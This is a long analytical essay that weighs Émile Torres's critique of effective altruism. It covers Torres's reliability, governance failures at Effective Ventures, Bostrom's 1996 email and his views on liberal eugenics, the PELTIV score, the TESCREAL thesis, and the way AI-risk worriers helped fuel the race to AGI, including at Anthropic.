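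This looks more like a small industry with very few employers than like a cult. An effective altruist in the Bay Area may find a job, home, friends and partner in the same circle, so complaining can put a lot at risk even if nobody worships a leader. The difference may not matter much to some insiders, and several of the women in the TIME article used the phrase "cult-like".

### Torres's reliability

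In 2022 a pseudonymous writer published a long article accusing Torres of distorting people's views and harassing several of them. Torres has denied the harassment, saying that one case consisted of a single message and that the accuser was dishonest.

One of the article's examples of how the movement treats critics involves a paper that Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published in December 2021 on how researchers should study existential risk. Torres later said that all three had begun the paper together, with Torres's name first, and that Torres had been "removed. Forcibly" after somebody told the other two to end the collaboration. Cremer said that, as she remembered it, Torres had worked only on a very early draft and had agreed to the split, and nobody had told her to end the collaboration. She left open whether someone had told Kemp to.

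Torres relies on Cremer for the PELTIV story, so her disagreement is awkward for them. It is a good reason to check what Torres writes, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim in the Truthdig essay is true. The essay's sources show that Torres made errors, such as misattributing the Ponzi quotation, but also sometimes understated the case, as with the early warnings about Bankman-Fried.

Torres's reliability matters most where they are the only witness, as with the threats and the unnamed insider who called the movement a "full grown apocalypse cult". Torres also used to be the only source for the claim about MacAskill's book budget, but now says the informant spoke to the Washington Post too, so someone else could in principle confirm it. The 2022 article has a similar weakness, since nobody knows who wrote it or whether they had a grudge.

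### Why a list can't show a pattern

Even if every item in the essay were accurate, the list would not show that effective altruists behave worse than other people, because Torres chose the cases for being bad and did not compare them with any other group. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, each with a one in 1,000 chance of doing something scandalous in a given year. It will produce about 15 scandals in eighteen months, which is more than enough to fill an essay. Torres could write the same essay even if the rate in similar groups were one in 500, twice the movement's.

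The complaints to Wise raise the same difficulty. More than 6,000 people attended the movement's main conferences in 2022, so 20 complaints a year is about one for every 300 attendees. But many effective altruists never attend, many victims never complain, and there seems to be no comparable figure for start-ups or universities. Wise told TIME that she could not say whether the problem was more common in the movement than elsewhere. The women thought it was worse, and their explanation was that people who believe they are saving humanity easily excuse how they treat those around them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether the problem is worse in the movement.

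This point is not a complete defense, though, because several of the cases involve the same few people. Effective Ventures' British board had five members at the start of February 2023, and four of them, Cotton-Barratt, Zabel, MacAskill and Beckstead, had either worked on the Wytham Abbey purchase or heard the 2018 complaints about Bankman-Fried. The Charity Commission found that the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, and that it had neglected its own financial procedures as its income grew. This was bad governance regardless of how other organizations compare. The cases therefore show a pattern at one important charity, a narrower claim than Torres's but much easier to defend.

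### The general defence

A week after Torres's essay appeared, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended the movement's principles in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). He argues that it is misleading to present mistakes incidental to those principles as criticisms of effective altruism "as such", and he considers the movement's sociology of limited philosophical interest. This is a good defence of donating to effective charities, but it doesn't answer Torres, whose essay is about the sociology.

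Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, from later that month, credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria and other diseases, and with treating 25 million cases of chronic parasitic infection. On these figures, the movement's good works far outweigh its financial blunders. The money lost on Wytham Abbey could have saved about 1 percent as many lives as Alexander counts.

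Critics answer that good results do not excuse bad governance. Effective altruists, who judge charities by results, have their own reason to agree, because a charity that drives away talented women or vouches for a fraudster will do less good.

Torres ended the essay by suggesting that the scandals had damaged the movement's brand "perhaps irreparably", but the damage was not irreparable. In October 2025 its supporters met for a conference near Times Square, where attendees received shirts with the message that the world is awful, better than it once was and capable of being much better (Levov, *Getting Good*, 2026). A year later The Economist called effective altruism the most important idea of the century. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement has close ties to the leading AI companies and still faces accusations of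 cult-like behaviour. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom many regard as a key early figure, now denies any link to the movement.

The movement may also soon have far more money. Puel's *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's stock market listing could send up to $156 billion to philanthropy. Nobody knows how much of that will reach effective altruist causes, but a third of it would be more than donors had committed to the movement before FTX collapsed.

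## Eugenics, TESCREAL and AI safety

Torres's case that effective altruism is a dangerous worldview depends much more on the claim that its leading thinkers inherited their ideas from eugenics than on bad governance at one charity, which would not make the worldview dangerous. The best-known evidence for the eugenics claim is the email Bostrom wrote in 1996.

### The email and the apology

Bostrom was a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics when he told the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, that Black people were "more stupid" than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, by which he meant that Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity as a whole. He added that most people would hear a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness suited the list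 but might not work on the public.

Torres's November essay quotes Bostrom's email accurately but omits that he denied disliking Black people and conceded he might be "wrong about the facts". Both remarks appear in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which opened Torres's series in January 2023. They soften the email only a little. Bostrom used the slur to show how others would misunderstand him, but he stated the claim about intelligence as his own view.

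Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the thread, one of whom confirmed that it was real. Torres also asked Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg, about it, and Sandberg alerted Bostrom. On 9 January 2023, before Torres's article came out, Bostrom published the email himself with an apology.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the message completely, called the slur repulsive and said the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". That is hard to reconcile with an email in which he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was not his area of expertise and that he would leave the debate to others.

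Torres says that the apology "didn't walk back his claims about race and 'intelligence'". This is slightly too strong, since Bostrom rejected the whole email, though he didn't say the claim was false. In January Torres went further, finding it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still believes the claim. But people decline to answer questions for many reasons, including ignorance and stubbornness, so the conclusion isn't that difficult to avoid.

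Oxford investigated and gave its conclusions on 10 August 2023. Bostrom has published only an extract, which contains an ellipsis. In it, the university says that it does not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. Torres's essay, published three months later, says only that the investigation "ultimately did nothing to penalize" him, not that it cleared him. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, but the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring years before the email resurfaced, so the email was at most one cause among several.

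The essay also describes the movement's reaction one-sidedly. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Torres omits this and quotes a forum user whose opinion of Bostrom had "(slightly)" risen because he had not compromised his honesty. That user, commenting under *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, said they were Black, which makes the remark weaker evidence of racism in the movement.

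### What Bostrom wrote about fertility

Six years after the email, Bostrom published a paper on existential risks that helped launch longtermism. It includes a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, which cause a population's inherited qualities to decline. Torres quotes the part where Bostrom notes a negative correlation "in some places" between intellectual achievement and fertility, and imagines humanity evolving into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

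The essay stops there, but Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had in fact risen dramatically over the past century, though it was unclear whether people had become more intelligent. He added that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence and health. He thought natural evolution was in any case much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the issue moot. He listed the scenario as a possible "crunch", in which humanity survives but never reaches its potential, and considered crunches much less likely than sudden disasters.

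Torres is correct that Bostrom listed the scenario as a type of existential risk, but Bostrom then dismissed it, which changes the meaning a good deal. The passage still won't reassure Torres, because one of Bostrom's reasons for not worrying was that parents would be able to select better genes, the practice Torres objects to.

In January Torres also argued that the words "in some places" had a racial meaning, since white people had lower fertility than other groups at the time. This is guesswork, and a 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg is better evidence. They repeated the fertility claim and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which reported that non-white people had lower test scores and more children. Citing a paper for one result doesn't mean accepting the rest, but that paper is a strange source for Bostrom, who says he has no particular interest in group differences.

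The essay's claim about Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, has weaker support. Torres writes that Bostrom "co-authored a paper in which he approvingly cites" Murray, but doesn't name the paper. In the January Truthdig article, Torres had attributed the citation to a chapter by Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, which used the book's figures on how IQ relates to poverty, crime and school dropout. Either Torres misremembered who wrote the chapter, or there is another paper that Torres has not identified.

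### Liberal eugenics

Torres calls Bostrom an advocate of liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose genetic enhancements for their children without state coercion. This is accurate in substance. The 1996 email apparently didn't mention eugenics, as Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, pointed out. Bostrom raised the subject in his apology, where he rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but said he favoured wide parental choice, including some enhancements.

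The older eugenicists restricted immigration, banned marriages between races and sterilised about 20,000 people in California against their will. Torres argues that the new eugenics would have much the same results without coercion, making societies more uniform, less free and more unequal. Inequality is a plausible worry, because rich parents would presumably buy enhancements first. But this is a prediction about the effects of a policy, and calling the policy eugenics doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true.

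The word "eugenics" also covers too much. Fertility clinics in Britain and the United States already screen embryos for disease, and if that is eugenics, so is a lot of ordinary medicine. But Bostrom has considered going much further. In 2014 he published a paper arguing that scientists could raise IQ by up to 130 points if they picked the embryos with the best genetic markers for intelligence, made new embryos from them and repeated this ten times. Someone can accept screening for disease and still find that prospect alarming.

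### The PELTIV score

The essay's other link to eugenics is PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer described it in Vox in January 2023, based on a leaked Centre for Effective Altruism document. Staff were testing it to score people at the movement's conferences and find those likely to become dedicated. People with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. About 9 percent of people score that high on the usual scale. People who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations got the highest.

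Cremer also reported that when she confronted the person behind the score, he told her that the Centre had discarded it. Torres omits this and writes that the Centre "was planning on using it".

Torres thinks the use of IQ "gestures back" to eugenics. But eugenicists wanted to control who had children, whereas the Centre wanted to know whom to recruit. The score better supports the complaint that the movement was introducing itself to the public with malaria nets while some of its staff were drafting a formula that gave people lower scores for working on poverty.

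### The argument behind the acronym

The essay uses the word TESCREAL only once, but the argument behind the term is its main link between a manor house, a crypto fraud and the race to build AGI. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating the series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion between them. They made the full case in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

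Besides effective altruism and longtermism, TESCREAL covers transhumanism and its optimistic 1990s offshoot, extropianism. It also includes singularitarians, who expect superhuman AI to transform the world, and cosmists, who want intelligent life to spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.

Gebru and Torres begin by asking why so many companies want to build AGI. Engineers can test a system made for a defined task, but nobody can list all the conditions under which a system meant to do everything ought to work, so Gebru and Torres consider such systems "inherently unsafe". They explain that the "normative framework" motivating much of the pursuit has its roots in eugenics, as summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They also argue that the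 same people and donors support all seven outlooks and see AGI as the route to a utopia of enhanced, immortal, space-faring minds.

The claim about eugenic roots combines claims about descent, resemblance and present belief. Torres documents the descent of transhumanism well. Julian Huxley, who developed the idea, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians took up transhumanism in the 1990s, and Bostrom, who was on their mailing list, later helped to found longtermism. But effective altruism also descends from Singer's argument about the drowning child, which has nothing to do with breeding. Torres points out that Singer co-wrote a 1985 book arguing that some infants with severe disabilities should be killed. Many people find that abhorrent, but Singer's concern was the welfare of the child and the family, not the gene pool.

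A movement's intellectual descent also proves little about what its members believe now. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but that is no reason to distrust a drug trial that uses their methods. A longtermist responding to Torres's earlier essays argued similarly that doctors' past experiments on prisoners of war do not discredit medicine.

Torres likens Huxley's line that humanity would be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny" to Ord's call to fulfil our long-term potential. The phrases are alike, but many preachers and politicians use similar ones. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, is more cautious, calling the enhancement projects of some prominent longtermists "reminiscent of" eugenics. It also cites a longtermist who argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for the future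 because people there are more innovative and productive.

That longtermist was Nick Beckstead, who made the claim in his doctoral thesis. Torres had earlier suggested that the passage could support white supremacy. Defenders replied that Beckstead's claim held only "all else being equal". In practice, they said, donations do much more good in poor countries, and Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to fight poverty while living on about $20,000 a year. His giving shows that he didn't favour the rich with his own money, but a less generous person could still use his argument to move money away from the poor.

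What people believe now matters most, and the evidence on that concerns individuals. Bostrom supports liberal eugenics. In a leaked email, Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the idea that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct". Torres names several others, but concedes in the same Truthdig article that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds such views. The evidence supports the claims that transhumanism descends from eugenics and that some influential people endorse such views today, but it does not show that a typical donor to malaria charities does.

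### Whether the seven belong together

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case that the movements share people and money. Bostrom wrote most of the World Transhumanist Association's introduction to its beliefs and became one of the best-known figures in effective altruism. In 2015 he, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Ord all attended an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation.

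Ozy Brennan, who wrote the reply in Asterisk, grants part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. But Brennan rejects the claim that shared assumptions make a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, objected more bluntly that he had never in his life met a cosmist.

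Torres answered in an FAQ that they had never claimed everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a "TESCREAList", and that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count. This is sensible, but it undermines the November essay, in which Torres says they would now "group EA under the acronym" and blames the scandals on the whole movement. If those effective altruists are exempt, Torres has to specify which others the charge against "the EA worldview" is about.

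James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he has a stake in the argument, but he is also someone the label describes badly. "Conspiracy theory" doesn't really fit, since Gebru and Torres rely mostly on what people have published and who openly funds them. The complaint about incompatible tenets is more serious, and the best answer is that philosophies can disagree and still belong to one movement, as rival sects can belong to one religion.

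In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the idea "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the omissions. The omissions matter because computer scientists set out in the 1950s to make machines that could simulate every aspect of intelligence, decades before anyone was an extropian. Companies also expect to make a lot of money from AGI. The seven outlooks may have persuaded some founders and donors, but the goal of building such machines is older than most of them and would have attracted investors anyway.

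Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative, which is for humanity to slow down or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan replies that before modern technology only about half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 percent today. This is a strong objection to halting innovation, but it doesn't bear on whether Torres describes Silicon Valley correctly.

### Builders and doomsayers

Torres says that effective altruism drives the race to build AGI, but also that many effective altruists expect AGI to kill everyone. People who expect that would seem to have a strong reason not to build it.

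Torres and Gebru reconcile enthusiasm for AGI with fear of it by treating the enthusiasts and the "doomers" as believers in the same prophecy. Both groups think AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, and they disagree mainly about which is likelier. Many doomers also think that somebody will build AGI regardless and that the best hope is for careful people to build it first, so their fear becomes a reason to build it.

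There is good evidence that this has happened. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had in his opinion done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping the AI company DeepMind find funding. Yudkowsky had meant his warnings about AGI to have the opposite effect. We don't know how fast the field would have moved without him.

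Torres's example of the apocalyptic side is Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. According to Torres, Yudkowsky argued that governments should use military strikes if necessary to prevent AGI, even if that might start a nuclear war that "kills nearly everyone on Earth". Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to enforce the ban. Torres describes the strikes and the nuclear risk correctly, but the article doesn't mention a war that kills nearly everyone, and Torres leaves out the international agreement that the strikes would enforce. The more extreme wording is closer to a since-deleted Twitter post in which Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population.

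Brennan's defence in Asterisk is that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan can't see how anybody would enforce it without the threat of force. This is awkward for Torres, although a treaty that relies on inspections and sanctions is very different from one under which members should prefer a war to a violation.

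Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks that AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of longtermism, because most people alive today would be among the victims. This is a good reply to the claim that concern about AI depends on counting trillions of digital people, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people worried about AI helped to start the AI race.

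Torres returned to that complaint in 2026 over Anthropic, using the company's stock market listing to attack effective altruism again. By November Torres was writing that the bounds of acceptable opinion were shifting towards TESCREAL. Anthropic is probably the best example in support of the theory. Jaan Tallinn, who had lent money to Alameda, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. Dario Amodei's denial of any link to the movement is hard to reconcile with that history, though a person can take money from effective altruists without being one.

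Anthropic describes its strategy as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Torres attributes nearly the same reasoning to the doomers, but Anthropic presents it as a justification. Longtermists who answered Torres's earlier essays similarly argued that they could not stop technological progress on their own, and that if they demanded a halt, they would lose the chance to steer it.

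AI safety researchers disagree about this. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no company can build superhuman AI safely with anything like current methods and that governments should stop all of them, including Anthropic. On that practical question they are closer to Torres than to Anthropic, although they still hope for the technological future that Torres rejects.
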